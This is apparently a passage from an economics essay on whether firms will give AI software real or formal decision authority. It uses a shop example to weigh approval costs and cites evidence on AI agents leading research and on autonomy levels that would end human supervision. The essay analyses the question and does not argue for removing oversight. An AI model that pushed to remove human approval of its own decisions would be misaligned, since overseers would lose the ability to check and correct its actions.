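So the convergence argument is right that real authority can pass to software, and replacing staff makes this more likely if it leaves fewer people who know the work. The argument is weaker on formal authority, because a bank can replace its loan officers with software that makes recommendations and have one manager sign off on them. The model also implies that firms have less reason to give formal authority to software than to people. A boss may give a subordinate the right to decide because the subordinate will look harder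 for good projects if the boss cannot overrule him. A program needs no such encouragement, so the firm can keep the right to overrule it without any loss of effort.

Competition rewards dropping an approval only if the approval costs more than it saves. In the invented shop, one action in ten is wrong, and the manager stops 30% of the bad refunds, which are worth $5 each. Checking a refund saves an average of 15 cents (0.1 × 0.3 × $5), while a minute of her time at $20 an hour costs 33 cents. The buyer stops 90% of the bad supplier orders, which are worth $5,000 each, so each check saves an average of $450, and even an hour of checking would cost only $20. A profit-seeking shop would stop requiring approval for refunds but keep requiring it for orders.

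This calculation includes only the firm's own losses. A clinic that bore none of the cost of its patients' injuries would drop too many approvals, and competition would make that worse. Liability rules, such as those in Utah's draft law, would make whoever runs the system bear some of the cost.

Company practice so far mostly fits the split between doing and deciding. Claude Code's users make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution to Claude, and Microsoft's developers mostly want to approve AI's work before it takes effect. Anthropic describes an experiment in which agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment,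 but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

The evidence comes largely from AI companies and software work, and it may soon be out of date. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step in 129 research sessions that had gone off course. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favours Claude, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, but the trend suggests that AI could come to make the decisions still left to humans. The share of research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A company that moved that work from AL4 to AL5 would give up human supervision as well as human labour. As of August, Anthropic had not done so for any kind of task it measured.
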